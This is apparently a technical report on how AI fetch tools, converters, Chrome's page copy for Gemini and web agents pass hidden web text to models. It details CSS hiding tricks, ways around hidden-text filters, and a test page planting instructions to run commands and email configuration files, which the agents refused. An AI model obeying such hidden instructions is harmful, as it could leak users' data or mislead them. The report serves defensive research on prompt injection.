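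Two bug reports describe WebKit leaving out text that was on the screen. The first concerns WebDriver, a standard interface for controlling a browser from another program, which has a command that returns an element's visible text. *GetElementText doesn't work for "overflow:hidden" element* (haruhisa.shin, 2024) reported that WebKit's version of the command returned nothing for a visible element. The element used `overflow:hidden`, the setting that cuts off G, but it had visible text inside its box. Moura (2024), replying to the report, agreed that it looked like a bug in WebKit's code. The second report, *Text content inside content-visibility* (Nguyen, 2024), concerns `content-visibility:hidden`, a CSS setting that hides an element's contents but has no effect on ordinary inline elements, such as a few words within a line. WebKit left those words out of `innerText` although they stayed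 on the screen.

To catch F, a script might check whether a sentence's box overlaps the part of the page on the screen, a test the standard calls intersecting the viewport. F fails it, but so does the library's address at the bottom of a long page until the visitor scrolls down. The script therefore has to work out whether scrolling could bring the text into view. Readers can't scroll left past the edge of an English page to reach F, but they often can on a page laid out from right to left, as in Arabic or Hebrew. Text nobody sees can also pass the test, since a document not shown to the user at all may still intersect its own viewport, according to WHATWG.

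The answer can also change while the page is open. Many sites start a paragraph at zero opacity and fade it in as the visitor scrolls, so a script that removed everything like C would lose real content. Both properties return M, as they do F, but only after its script has run. An attacker's script could also leave a sentence visible for the first tenth of a second, while the page is loading, and then turn it white. A visitor would be unlikely to notice, but an extractor that checked the page in that moment would find ordinary black text and pass it to the model.

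## Fetch tools that turn HTML into plain text or Markdown

Many AI products read web pages through a fetch tool that doesn't run a browser. The tool downloads the HTML, and a converter turns it into plain text or Markdown, a format that marks headings with # signs and puts links in brackets. Without a browser, the page has no layout, so the tool can't rely on `innerText` to leave out even the most obvious hidden text. Some converters look for signs of hiding in the HTML instead, but many include hidden sentences with the visible ones.

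### From a web address to an answer

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, goes through most of the steps that fetch tools have in common. Shilkov (2025), in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, worked them out by watching the program run. The main model supplies an address and a question about the page, and the tool does the rest:

1. It checks the address and asks an Anthropic server whether it may visit the domain.
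2. It downloads the page, up to about 10 MB.
3. It converts the HTML to Markdown with Turndown, an open-source JavaScript library.
4. It cuts the Markdown off after 100 KB.
5. It gives the remaining text and the question to a smaller, faster model (Haiku 3.5 at the time) and returns only that model's answer.

Many tools also delete certain tags before converting. The agent ZeroClaw, for example, drops scripts, style rules, menus, headers, footers, sidebars, forms and buttons, according to git.polymech.info's *fix(web-fetch)*. This removes clutter but does little against hidden text, because an attacker can put the text in an ordinary paragraph.

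The cut in step 4 saves money. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the guide to a similar tool for developers, estimates that a 100 KB page takes up about 25,000 tokens. Other tools return much less by default. The limit is 20,000 characters for the personal agent OpenClaw, according to OpenClaw's *Web fetch*. *Fetch MCP Server* lists a default limit of 5,000 characters for a widely copied fetch tool that uses MCP, a standard for connecting models to software.

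Cutting a page at a fixed length keeps whatever comes first in the source, which may not be what comes first on the screen. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* reports a test in which a page's CSS used up Claude Code's entire allowance, so the documentation further down never reached the model. An attacker could exploit this by putting a hidden sentence at the top of the source, followed by enough filler to push the visible article past the cut.

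Because of step 5, hidden text reaches the small model first, and the main model gets only a summary. Shilkov considers this a solid first defence, since an attacker has to trick one model and then trick a second through the first one's paraphrase. The small model's prompt, as printed in the article, contains no instruction against obeying the page, although Shilkov describes it as having one. Its main instruction is to answer concisely using only the page, and most of its other rules concern quotations and song lyrics. The defence also doesn't help against hidden text that is simply false. If someone asks when the library closes, "9 pm" is an accurate summary of the example page's hidden sentences.

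Claude Code still works in broadly this way. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a separate model call reads the text of most pages and answers the question. In recent versions, users with a claude.ai account get a dedicated subagent for this, which has its own context and normally runs on a Haiku model. The tool for developers instead puts the full text into the main model's context, although some models can first write code to filter it. Strands Agents' *strands.vended_tools.web_fetch.web_fetch* passes the Markdown to an analyst agent by default, but also has a mode that returns the whole page.

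Claude Code's requests state a preference for Markdown, so a server that has a Markdown version of a page can send it instead of HTML, and no conversion is needed. toolregistry-hub's web fetch tool also tries this first. The result is usually shorter and cleaner, but it gives a dishonest site an easy way to cloak, because the owner can add sentences to the Markdown version that aren't on the page people open. Markdown carries no styles, so a filter that looks for hidden text would find nothing suspicious about them.

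### What the HTML leaves out

Suppose the library moves the styling of sentence A into a separate file, as many sites do:

```
<link rel="stylesheet" href="site.css">
<p class="note">A: The library closes at 9 pm.</p>
```

A page can hide a paragraph by giving it the class `note` and putting the rule `.note { display: none }` in a separate file, `site.css`. A browser downloads the file, applies the rule and doesn't display the paragraph. A converter has only the HTML, so it can't tell that the paragraph is hidden.

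If the library changes the rule to `.note { color: black }`, the sentence appears on the screen, but the HTML stays exactly the same. A program that receives only the HTML must treat both versions of the page alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Better rules for inspecting the HTML can't fix this, because the color is set in the CSS file.

Besides downloading the stylesheet, the converter would need a CSS engine, the part of a browser that works out which rules match each element, which rule applies when several conflict, and which properties an element inherits from those around it. Some converters build a DOM, but a DOM alone holds no computed styles. Mozilla's instructions for its Readability library suggest building the DOM with jsdom when there is no browser. An older version advises developers to stop jsdom from running the page's scripts or fetching remote resources. That is sensible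 on a server that opens many strangers' pages, but it also prevents separate stylesheets from loading.

The example page is therefore an easy test for a converter, because its hiding styles are in `style` attributes on the sentences themselves. A converter can check those attributes if its developers programmed it to.

### Six converters and sentences A to K

BeautifulSoup is a Python library for parsing HTML. Its `get_text` function joins the text of the parsed page and ignores CSS. It skips comments and, since version 4.9, normally the contents of `script` and `style` elements. html2text, also written in Python, produces Markdown and skips scripts, styles and the page's head.

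Turndown applies the first rule that fits each element. According to its documentation, it removes no elements by default and outputs the text of any element that no other rule covers. That includes scripts and style blocks, which is consistent with the test in which CSS filled Claude Code's allowance. K, the JSON-LD sentence, therefore also comes out as text. A similar converter, htmd, passes all of Turndown's tests and skips `script` and `style` only if the developer sets that option, according to its documentation (Docs.rs, *htmd 0.5.5*).

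Readability comes from the reader view in Mozilla's Firefox browser, which shows an article without the surrounding menus and advertisements. It scores the parts of a page and keeps those most likely to be the article. It also has two visibility checks. The first is part of a quick test of whether a page is worth processing. In Mozilla's code, this check rejects elements with `display:none` in their own style, the `hidden` attribute, or `aria-hidden` set to true, though an exception for one class name keeps Wikipedia's mathematical images. *Module*, the documentation of a Ruby version, notes that this quick check doesn't cover `visibility:hidden`. The second check, used during extraction, does cover it in current versions.

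The names developers give elements also affect the score. A copy of Readability's code on Tangled contains a list of words that count against an element, including "hidden", and a list of words that count in its favour, including "article" and "story". These lists work when developers name elements honestly, but an attacker can call a hidden paragraph "story".

Trafilatura, a Python library for collecting article text, discards elements whose `style` attribute contains `display:none` or the word "hidden". This removes B, and also G because its one-pixel box uses `overflow:hidden`.

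Jina Reader is a hosted service that returns a page's text when a developer puts Jina's address before the page's URL. It opens the page in a real browser, runs Readability on it and converts the result with Turndown. It could therefore look up every element's computed style, but its usual Markdown output relies on Readability's narrower check. Developers can also request plain text from `innerText`, or Markdown without the Readability step, which brings back A and B.

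The table shows which sentences each tool passes on with its usual settings. The results are based on the tools' code and documentation, not on test runs.

| Sentence | BeautifulSoup | html2text | Turndown | Readability | Trafilatura | Jina Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, `display:none` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Usually no |
| B, `visibility:hidden` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Usually no |
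| C, zero opacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D, zero font size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E, white on white | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F, off-screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G, tiny clipped box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| H, covered text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I, HTML comment | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| J, meta description | No | No | No | Separate field | Separate field | Separate field |
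| K, JSON-LD | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

For the last three tools, "yes" means only that no rule removes the sentence for being hidden. They may still drop it if they classify it as outside the article, which is hard to predict on a page as short as the library notice. "Separate field" means that the tool returns the description apart from the main text, so J reaches the model only if the developer passes that field on.

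Turndown returns the same nine sentences as `textContent`, and Readability returns the same six as `innerText`. Readability's match with `innerText` depends on the `style` attributes. If the library moved all its styles to `site.css`, `innerText` would still leave out A and B, but nothing would cause Readability or Trafilatura to drop any of A to H.

### Which products use which converter

The evidence that Claude Code uses Turndown is Shilkov's observation from October 2025, and Anthropic may have changed the converter since. The developer tool seems to work differently. *Key Findings* reports no sign of CSS in that tool's output, although menus and similar clutter made up an estimated 60 to 65% of one short page. These findings come from Claude's descriptions of what it received, which are weaker evidence than a log.

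OpenClaw's fetch tool extracts text with Readability, according to its documentation. The tool doesn't run JavaScript, so M, the sentence that a script adds, wouldn't reach the model. If Readability fails, OpenClaw can retry through an outside service such as Firecrawl. The small agent folderbot uses BeautifulSoup. LlamaIndex, a library for building AI applications, includes page readers based on BeautifulSoup, html2text and Trafilatura. A community web tool for LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, can optionally produce plain text with the JavaScript library html-to-text.

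The Model Context Protocol (MCP) fetch tool can convert the same page differently on two computers, depending on whether they have Node.js, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser. *mcp-server-fetch 2025.4.7* lists two converters among its components, ReadabiliPy and markdownify, which writes the Markdown. ReadabiliPy runs Mozilla's Readability if Node.js is installed. Otherwise it uses its own Python code, which lacks Mozilla's visibility check. The installation notes recommend Node.js because it makes the tool use a "more robust" simplifier, but they don't mention hidden text. Someone who skips this optional step may therefore let hidden text through.

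Other products also switch methods from page to page. toolregistry-hub tries up to five methods in turn, judging the quality of the text after each. If its article extractor does badly, it tries a simpler parser, and only later a browser. According to *Web Fetch Tool (`web_fetch`)*, Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, normally has the Gemini API read the page, but downloads it to the user's computer if the API can't reach it. A tool that removes hidden text from one page may therefore leave it in on another.

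### Saxton's fake council page

On 15 September 2026, Adrian Saxton tested a home-built system of AI agents with a fake council page about bin collections. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes the page as authentic-looking. It listed an annual price of £52, £40 for a second bin, and collections on Tuesday in the north of the district and Thursday in the south.

Saxton planted six instructions for AI readers. Five were hidden from view: in an HTML comment, in a `display:none` block, in white text on white, in an image's alt text (the description that screen readers read aloud), and in a one-pixel element that was also hidden from screen readers. The sixth was a visible note for AI assistants. One instruction was to say that the subscription was free. The others were to run a command, start another agent, write a file, create a task, and send Saxton's configuration files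 to an outside email address.

All of the six notes except the comment and the alt text reached the model. According to Saxton, an extractor keeps the page's text nodes and doesn't apply CSS, so the `display:none` block, the white text and the one-pixel element came through as ordinary text, like the visible note. Comments and alt text aren't text nodes, so they were left out. In Saxton's earlier tests, hidden text got through every extractor.

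That explanation fits BeautifulSoup, but other converters would have passed on a different set of instructions. Readability would have removed the `display:none` block, and also the one-pixel element if Saxton hid it from screen readers in the usual way, with `aria-hidden`. Turndown would probably have passed on the alt text too, so five of the six instructions would have reached the model. The list of Turndown's rules on Tessl includes one for images, and Markdown puts an image's alt text in square brackets before its address.

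Saxton then asked about the bins from a phone, through a run configured like the system's scheduled jobs, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time, the AI gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and followed none of them. Saxton checked the system afterwards and found no new files, tasks, sent emails or agents.

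The result is encouraging, especially for the research agent, which had the tools to carry out most of the requests. But Saxton reports only one question on each route, and an attack with a one-in-three chance of success would fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. The instructions were also easy to spot. A request to email configuration files is out of place on a page about bins, and even the false price was phrased as a request to tell Saxton something. If the page had simply stated in white text that the subscription was free, the model would have had no instruction to recognise.

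Saxton limits what an agent can do after it has read a page, and doesn't rely on the model's judgement either. Only one context may read web text, and it has read-only tools. As a second barrier, Claude Code runs a small program, called a hook, before every tool call. If that context has already read a page and the call would write, send or run something, the hook exits with code 2 and Claude Code cancels the call. No agent attempted a forbidden call during the test, so the hook blocked nothing. Saxton tests it separately by replaying recorded calls.

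This method doesn't depend on the converter. It works the same way for white text, visible text and tricks that nobody has thought of yet, because the hook doesn't need to detect whether a sentence was hidden or malicious. However, each tool call needs an extra process, and the agent can no longer read a page and then, say, save a file in the same run. The method also doesn't prevent wrong answers, so the agent could still have told Saxton that the subscription was free.

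Filtering out all text addressed to an AI wouldn't be a good substitute, because legitimate pages contain such text too. That autumn Saxton came across two such pages, one of them a company's API documentation with an instruction for AI readers to fetch an index file first. The Markdown version of OpenClaw's page on its fetch tool begins with nearly the same instruction.

### OpenClaw's list of hiding styles

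OpenClaw tries to filter out hidden text before it reaches the model. According to *The Invisible Attack*, a blog post about a public security report on this filter, OpenClaw removes elements with `display:none`, `visibility:hidden`, `opacity:0`, `font-size:0` or transparent text, along with zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. On the example page, it would therefore remove A, B, C and D, two more than Readability.

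The filter would miss E. It catches `color:transparent` but not `color:white` or near-whites such as `#fefefe`, `snow` and `ghostwhite`. It also lets through letters one pixel high, because their size isn't zero, and pale grey text on a background of the same grey.

The security report suggested adding rules to reject text whose red, green and blue values are all at least 240 out of 255, letters of three pixels or less, and text that matches the background set on its own element. These rules would catch every example above, but the first would also delete white headings on dark banners. An attacker could evade all three by putting normal-sized `#111` text inside a `#111` panel, because the text is nearly black and its paragraph has no background of its own to compare.

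Longer lists have the same problem, because they match how a style is written, while visibility depends on what the browser finally draws. CSS offers many ways to write the same effect. Besides `opacity:0`, an author can use `opacity:0.001` or `filter:opacity(0)`. The blog post adds colours stored under an invented name, as in `color:var(--sneaky)`, white gradients behind white text, and blending modes that merge letters into the background. Browser makers also keep adding properties, such as `content-visibility`, and somebody has to add each new one to the list.

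A filter that looks for hiding styles can miss text that is hidden without one. Sentence H, for example, is a plain paragraph hidden only because a navy panel sits on top of it, and the panel uses the same kinds of styles as many menus and pop-ups. A style rule can also hide a paragraph on a computer but show it on a phone, so the filter's author has to choose which screen size to use when deciding whether text is hidden.

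A stricter filter also removes more legitimate text. Another filter, documented in Docs.rs' *nab 0.10.3*, deletes comments addressed to AI and any text inside elements with `display:none` or `aria-hidden`, but `aria-hidden` text can be visible on the screen. The website checker described in squirrelscan's *Hidden text and links* exempts screen-reader text and collapsed panels. These exemptions matter even more in an assistant's filter, because a closed panel may contain the answer to the user's question.

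The blog post therefore describes the filter as one layer among several, along with marking web text as untrusted and checking the model's tool calls afterwards. OpenClaw added such marking in version 2026.2.12. These labels reduce the risk but don't remove it. Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed hidden instructions more often when the page was converted to plain text, so the conversion may even help the attacker.

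The other option is to render the page and compare the text with what appears on the screen, but this is too slow to do on every fetch, according to the blog post. The fetch tool described in Docs.rs' *servo-fetch 0.11.2* is a compromise. It contains a small browser engine, so it can check computed styles, including those from separate stylesheets. Its script multiplies an element's opacity by that of every element that contains it and flags the text if the result is below 0.01, so it also catches paragraphs made transparent by a parent element. It also flags invisible elements, text indented far off the screen, and tiny clipped boxes.

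On the example page, that script would flag A, B, C and G. It would miss D, whose letters have no height but whose paragraph is still as wide as the page. It would also miss F, because it checks for large indents but not positions. It would miss E and H because it doesn't check colours or overlap. To save time, it stops after 5,000 elements and examines only certain tags. The `<b>` tag isn't one of them, so the script would miss a sentence inside `<b style="opacity:0">` even at the top of the page.

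## What Gemini in Chrome reads from a page

Gemini in Chrome is a Google AI assistant that runs in a browser panel. It doesn't need a fetch tool to read the page a user is viewing, because Chrome has already downloaded the page, applied its stylesheets and laid it out. When the user opens the panel, Chrome shares the current tab's content by default, according to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*. Much of the code that prepares this content is public as part of Chromium, but the code that then handles it on Google's servers is not.

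### How Chrome builds its copy

Chrome makes a structured copy of a page, called Annotated Page Content (APC), for its AI features. According to Chromium's readme, *Annotated Page Content (APC)*, Chrome builds this copy by walking through the layout tree, not the DOM. It creates a node for each box that holds structured content or has a clear role, such as a heading, link or table, and keeps the nodes in the page's visual order.

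The readme calls the choice of tree critical, because the layout tree includes only content that the browser renders. This solves the stylesheet problem that most converters can't handle. If the library moved its `display:none` rule to `site.css`, Chrome would still leave out sentence A. But the tree also includes sentences that are in white text or off-screen, because they still have layout boxes.

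APC also includes some visible text that `innerText` misses. Chromium's *common quality data.proto* (2023), the file that defines APC's fields, notes that text CSS inserts before an element gets its own node. The tree also covers pages embedded in an `iframe`, although Chrome can leave out those from other sites. If the library showed its holiday hours in an `iframe` from its own site, the copy would include them.

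A node can record the following:

- **Text:** the words themselves, and whether the author stressed them with bold, italics or similar.
- **Size:** one of five steps from XS to XL, with M as the default. The search-optimisation agency Dejan, in Dejan's *Google Uses Chrome to Supply Context to Gemini Chat*, explains that the step depends on the ratio of the text's size to the page's base size.
- **Colour:** the text colour as red, green, blue and alpha (transparency). There is no field for the background colour.
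- **Position:** an outer box, which shows where the element would be if nothing cut it off, and a visible box, which shows what remains after surrounding elements and the edges of the window have cut it.
- **Interactivity:** whether a user can click the element or move to it with the keyboard, and which elements are in front of others.

Chrome fills in the boxes for all nodes only in a mode called "actionable", meant for features that need to know what a user can interact with. The default mode includes text, size and colour, but for interactivity it records only how far an area scrolls.

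The copy always omits scripts, because users don't see them, so it leaves out K, the JSON-LD sentence. In December 2025 the readme also listed audio, video, SVG graphics and canvases (areas on which scripts draw) as missing. By June 2026, Chromium's field definitions covered the text inside an SVG graphic and a canvas's width and height, but not words drawn on the canvas. APC would therefore lack a closing time drawn there, even though visitors could see it.

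Some fields hold text that people don't normally see. An image node carries the image's alt text, which in Saxton's test with the fake council page didn't reach the model. In actionable mode, a node can also have a label taken from content that the browser doesn't render. Suppose the library added this button:

```
<p id="a" style="display:none">A: The library closes at 9 pm.</p>
<button aria-labelledby="a">Opening hours</button>
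```

The `aria-labelledby` attribute tells screen readers to use another element's text as the button's name. A visitor sees only "Opening hours", but by the field's definition, sentence A could come back into APC as the button's label, even though its paragraph has no box.

### How much of the copy Gemini receives

For the Gemini panel, code-named "glic", an early version of Chromium's *glic page context fetcher* collected only the page's `innerText` and a screenshot. By version 139, from August 2025, the panel could also request APC, a limited number of meta tags and the contents of PDFs. Chromium's *glic.mojom*, which defines these requests, makes each item optional, so it doesn't show which ones the panel actually requested. The reply always includes the page's address, which matters for attacks that put instructions after the # sign.

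The field definitions from June 2026 show more directly that Gemini in Chrome captures APC, at least some of the time. They include a section for information about the page "when Gemini in Chrome captures Annotated Page Content", with details of an accompanying screenshot.

In July 2026, Dejan tested what Gemini receives by sharing a tab and asking Gemini to show its input. Gemini returned Markdown in which each heading, paragraph and table cell had a number, such as `{#456}`. The readme describes the same format. A model's account of its own input is usually weak evidence, since the model can make things up. This account is more credible because Dan Petrovic, the author, says the numbers match the ones Chrome assigns and that he can reproduce them.

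In another of Dejan's tests, Gemini correctly reported an account balance from an open online banking page. An ordinary fetch tool couldn't have done this because it isn't signed in to the user's bank. The test confirms that Gemini gets the page as the user's browser has it, but the balance could have come from APC, `innerText` or a screenshot.

Gemini receives only part of the tree. On Dejan's home page, Chrome extracted 471 nodes and Gemini received 198 of them, or 42%. The article describes the missing nodes as containers and layout wrappers. But in a comment below it, Petrovic says that Google's servers filter out some nodes and that he hasn't established the criteria. Those criteria could include whether text is hidden, but Dejan reports no test with hidden text.

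In September 2025, a Hacker News commenter quoted Google's privacy page: "Some of the page content Gemini uses might not be visible to you." The quotation is second-hand, and it could refer to ordinary text further down the page. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists "page context and URL from Chrome" among the data it collects but doesn't describe the context's format.

APC is very probably the main text Gemini uses when a user shares a web page. What Google's servers remove from it is unknown.

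### The find-in-page rule

The first design principle in APC's readme is completeness, which covers content that a user can reach by scrolling or searching as well as content already in view. Khushal Sagar, a Chromium engineer, put the rule more exactly in the code review *[APC] Obey aria-hidden* (Leventhal and Sagar, 2026), where he said the team keeps text in the tree if the user can get to it with find-in-page, the browser's search for words on the current page.

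The rule makes sense for an assistant, because someone who asks when the library closes wants the answer even if it is inside a collapsed panel. A copy limited to what is on the screen would also change every time the user scrolled.

Chrome saves time by not laying out certain sections that the user can't currently see. APC used to skip these sections because they had no boxes to read, but a Chromium change titled *blink*, after the browser's engine, added them. If find-in-page could reach such a section, Chrome now styles it, lays it out and prepares it for painting, as find-in-page itself does. This gives AI features text that isn't on the screen.

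Chrome marks these sections with a role called "content hidden". The field definitions give the example of `hidden=until-found`, an HTML setting that hides a section until somebody searches for words in it. An attacker could use the same setting to hide an instruction, since few visitors will search for a sentence they don't know is there. A program that checked the role could detect the hidden text. But the Markdown samples in Dejan's article don't include these roles, so the model may not receive them.

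The rule is also a poor test for text that is hidden on purpose. A search for "9 pm" should find white sentence E, because the browser treats its letters as part of the page. Under the rule, E therefore belongs in the copy, just as the visible closing time does.

### The aria-hidden review of March 2026

In March 2026, Aaron Leventhal of Google proposed a Chromium change that would remove any element with `aria-hidden`, and everything inside it, from APC. That attribute hides content only from screen readers.

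Sagar, the reviewer, asked whether find-in-page could reach such text. If it could, removing the text would break the rule, and Sagar suggested keeping it but marking it as something the AI shouldn't act on. Leventhal confirmed that find-in-page could reach it. ARIA, the set of attributes that includes `aria-hidden`, never changes how a page looks or behaves in the browser. It only expresses the author's intent, and Leventhal thought it was bad to go against that intent.

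Leventhal then proposed marking the content instead of removing it. Interactive elements would get a new "disabled" reason, and everything under `aria-hidden` would get the "content hidden" role. Sagar doubted the second mark because that role was for text the user couldn't see, and `aria-hidden` text is usually visible. They agreed on only the first mark. The content stays in the tree, and by June 2026 the field definitions included `aria-hidden` as a reason for treating an element as disabled.

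This was the better choice for a copy that should match the screen, because Leventhal's original change, like nab's filter, would have removed words that the user can read and might ask about.

It would also have removed one common form of hidden text. An attacker can hide an instruction from sighted visitors by putting it in a one-pixel box, and from people with screen readers by adding `aria-hidden`. Unlike Readability, APC keeps such an element. The mark probably doesn't help, since Leventhal proposed it for elements that have interaction data, which an ordinary paragraph may lack. The default mode doesn't record the mark at all.

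### Sentences A to H and N

The table applies these rules to the example page. Every result is derived from Chromium's documents or code, not from a test. The last column shows what information a filter could get from the node in actionable mode.

| Sentence | In APC? | Basis (not tested) | Clue in the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, `display:none` | No | Readme: no box, so no node | None |
| B, `visibility:hidden` | Unclear | Readme: B has a box, but no stated rule covers `visibility` | Unknown |
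| C, zero opacity | Probably yes | Readme: opacity doesn't remove the box | None, because the text colour is still black |
| D, zero font size | Probably yes | Readme: the text still has a box | Size XS and an empty outer box |
| E, white on white | Yes | Readme: colour doesn't affect the box | White text, but no background colour |
| F, off-screen | Yes | Readme: off-screen boxes are in the layout tree | Outer box far to the left |
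| G, tiny clipped box | Yes | Readme: the text has a box | Visible box of at most one pixel |
| H, covered text | Yes | Readme: the text has an ordinary box | Probably none |
| N, closed accordion | Probably yes | Code change on skipped sections | Probably the "content hidden" role |

C to H are the same six sentences that `innerText` returns. It is unclear whether APC includes B. A walk through the layout tree would reach B's box, but the find-in-page rule doesn't justify keeping text that a search can't reveal. `innerText` has a special rule that removes B, and APC may have one too.

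N fits the code change because Chrome skips its layout and, under the 2021 proposal, find-in-page can open the accordion. However, the only example in the field definitions is `hidden=until-found`.

### What colour, size and position could tell a filter

A program could use the boxes to catch D, F and G fairly easily. APC records the whole area that a visitor can reveal by scrolling, so a filter could tell F, which is outside that area, from text further down the page. However, according to a note in the field definitions, the outer box may be wrong for off-screen text in an `iframe`, so an attacker might evade this check by moving F into one.

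Size and colour are less useful for detecting hidden text. The size scale has no step for zero, so D and ordinary fine print may both be labelled XS. The alpha value would reveal `color:transparent`, but not C, which is transparent because of the element's opacity rather than its text colour.

H is even harder to filter out, because the tree would probably contain the sentence but not the navy panel covering it. APC records which elements are in front of others, and a filter might use that to find covered text. But the panel is an empty `div` used only for styling, and Chrome doesn't create nodes for those.

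A filter could find C, E and H by checking the boxes against the screenshot. According to the readme, a program can use the boxes to match each node to its place in a picture of the page. If E's place in the screenshot is plain white, nobody can read E. This would work only for the part of the page in the screenshot, and only when Chrome has computed the boxes, which it doesn't always do.

Chromium's engineers have tended to leave the boxes out when they could. One change made them optional because they take a lot of computation and not every feature clearly needs them. Another, *Disable include geometry for the AI data page context APC*, turned them off for one feature because they made the copy larger and were "likely not needed". Chromium's browser-side code also has a setting that works in the opposite direction, putting every request into actionable mode.

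None of the documented uses of this data involve hidden text. Chromium's *[APC] Use actionable annotated page content for submission verification* uses the boxes to help check whether a form has gone through, and mentions that this fixes a problem with Spotify. In February 2026, Lin's *[APC] Redact sensitive payment fields from screenshots using APC* proposed using APC to black out payment details in screenshots. According to the comment on text size, a model needs only to distinguish relatively small text from relatively large text, which suggests that the field is meant to convey emphasis.

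Neither the readme nor the field definitions mention a filter that compares these values to find hidden text. According to the readme, the team behind each feature is responsible for privacy and security. Google may run such a filter on its servers, where more than half of the nodes in Dejan's test disappeared. If it doesn't, the model is unlikely to detect the trick from the text alone, because the Markdown samples contain no colours, sizes or positions.

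In August 2026, a reader asked Petrovic whether hidden paragraphs could explain a page to language models. He replied that they might add some context in Gemini in Chrome but would probably backfire in Google's AI search results. His reply was an opinion about how the systems work, not a test result.

WebKit, Safari's engine, takes a more direct approach by filtering hidden text out of its text extraction results. Hsieh (2025), in *[AutoFill Debugging] Filter out hidden text when sanitizing text extraction results*, proposed the filter on 29 September 2025, and the project accepted the code the same day. The bug report doesn't list which kinds of hidden text the filter removes.

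## Agents that read page structure and agents that read screenshots

Gemini's panel in Dejan's tests only answered questions about a page. A web agent also clicks buttons, fills in forms and moves on to other pages, so it needs a view of the page that lets it choose an action and specify where to carry it out. It works in steps. *SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injections, writes one step as:

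*a*ₜ = π(*p*, *h*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

Here *p* is the prompt, containing the developer's instructions and the user's request, *h*ₜ is the history of earlier steps, and *x*ₜ is the agent's current view of the page. The model, π, uses these to pick the next action, *a*ₜ. The browser carries it out and the agent gets a new view. Hidden text enters through *x*ₜ. Because the history includes earlier views, the text can also affect the agent's actions after the agent leaves the page.

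In *SnapGuard* the view is a screenshot. Other agents get the page's structure as text, and some get both.

### What each kind of agent receives

Playwright MCP lets a model control a browser through Playwright, Microsoft's open-source automation software. By default it describes the page with an accessibility snapshot, a text version of the accessibility tree. In the format shown in Playwright's *Snapshots*, a button on the library's page would take up one line:

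```
- button "Opening hours" [ref=e5]
```

The model presses the button by sending a click command for `e5`. These references stop working when the page changes, so most of the tools return a new snapshot after each action.

Playwright's guide says accessibility snapshots use fewer tokens than screenshots, identify the exact element to click, and work with models that can't process images. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) used the accessibility tree in its main experiments for similar reasons.

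The quality of a snapshot depends on the site's markup. According to *Building Browser Agents*, many sites fall short of the accessibility guidelines because their developers never did the extra work. A snapshot also leaves out anything that exists only as a picture. Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends adding screenshots for maps, charts, image editors and custom controls without accessibility labels.

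The agent in OpenAI's browser Atlas also used this kind of markup. OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* explains that the agent interprets pages through ARIA labels and roles, and it advises site owners to add descriptive labels to buttons, menus and forms. Like `aria-labelledby` in Chrome's copy, these labels can contain text that visitors don't see. Atlas has since closed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, reported that it would close on 9 August 2026 and that OpenAI was moving its browsing features into a ChatGPT desktop app, which may read pages differently.

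An agent that works only from screenshots gets no page text and no list of elements. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) calls this type a computer-use agent. One example is Skyvern, which, according to Fayolle and colleagues, uses screenshots to find and operate page elements. Such an agent doesn't depend on the site's markup and can also operate desktop programs. However, the model takes longer to process an image and has to estimate where to click.

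A screenshot also leaves out information that could expose an attack. The benchmark on visual prompt injection includes a pop-up with the heading "Welcome back" and a blue "Continue" button. The HTML shows that the button links to a malware file, but the screenshot does not. Some detectors need page text, so the researchers could test those only on agents that receive it.

Many agents use both page structure and screenshots. Playwright's guide suggests using the snapshot for clicking and the screenshot for understanding the layout. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how some phone agents use the structure to draw numbered boxes on the screenshot, so that the model can answer "tap element 3". Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which became generally available in August 2026, probably uses both too. Anthropic hasn't published how it works, but Fayolle and colleagues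 think it relies on rendered page content and screenshots.

### Sentences A to H in a snapshot and in a screenshot

The snapshot results below follow from Chromium's accessibility tree rules, and the screenshot results follow from how the browser paints each sentence. Neither column comes from a test of the example page.

| Sentence | In an accessibility snapshot? | Readable in a screenshot? |
|---|---|---|
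| A, `display:none` | No | No |
| B, `visibility:hidden` | No | No |
| C, zero opacity | Yes | No, but slightly higher opacity may be |
| D, zero font size | Probably yes | No, but very small letters may be |
| E, white on white | Yes | No, but near-white letters may be |
| F, off-screen | Yes | No |
| G, tiny clipped box | Yes | No, at most one coloured pixel |
| H, covered text | Yes | No |

The snapshot keeps C to H, as do `innerText` and probably Chrome's Annotated Page Content. An agent that reads the raw DOM would also get A and B. The accessibility tree exists for people who can't see the page, so colour, position and overlap mostly don't affect it.

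Playwright can add each element's position and size to the snapshot. With that option on, F would have a horizontal position of about −9999, and G would be one pixel wide and high. A filter could catch both, but it would also remove text that developers hide this way for screen readers.

A screenshot contains none of the eight sentences because the browser takes it after applying every style, cutting off whatever overflows and painting the navy panel over H. The agent's developer therefore doesn't need a list of CSS tricks. Murray's detector relies on hidden text being missing from the page image. For an off-screen sentence like F, the matching part of the image has no area, so the character recognition software finds nothing in it. Murray tested the detector on ten web pages that covered the tricks in A to H and a font that draws every letter as a blank, and it found the hidden text on all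 ten.

Faint text is different, because it leaves a trace in the picture. A screenshot stores each colour of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255. If black text has opacity α and the background is white, the value of a letter's pixels is:

255 × (1 − α)

At zero opacity, as in C, the result is 255, the same as the background, so the letters are invisible. At 3% it is about 247. A difference of 8 steps is hard for a person to notice, but software can detect it by comparing the numbers. At an opacity of 0.001, the value rounds back to 255, so the text would get past OpenClaw's rule against `opacity:0` but wouldn't appear in a screenshot.

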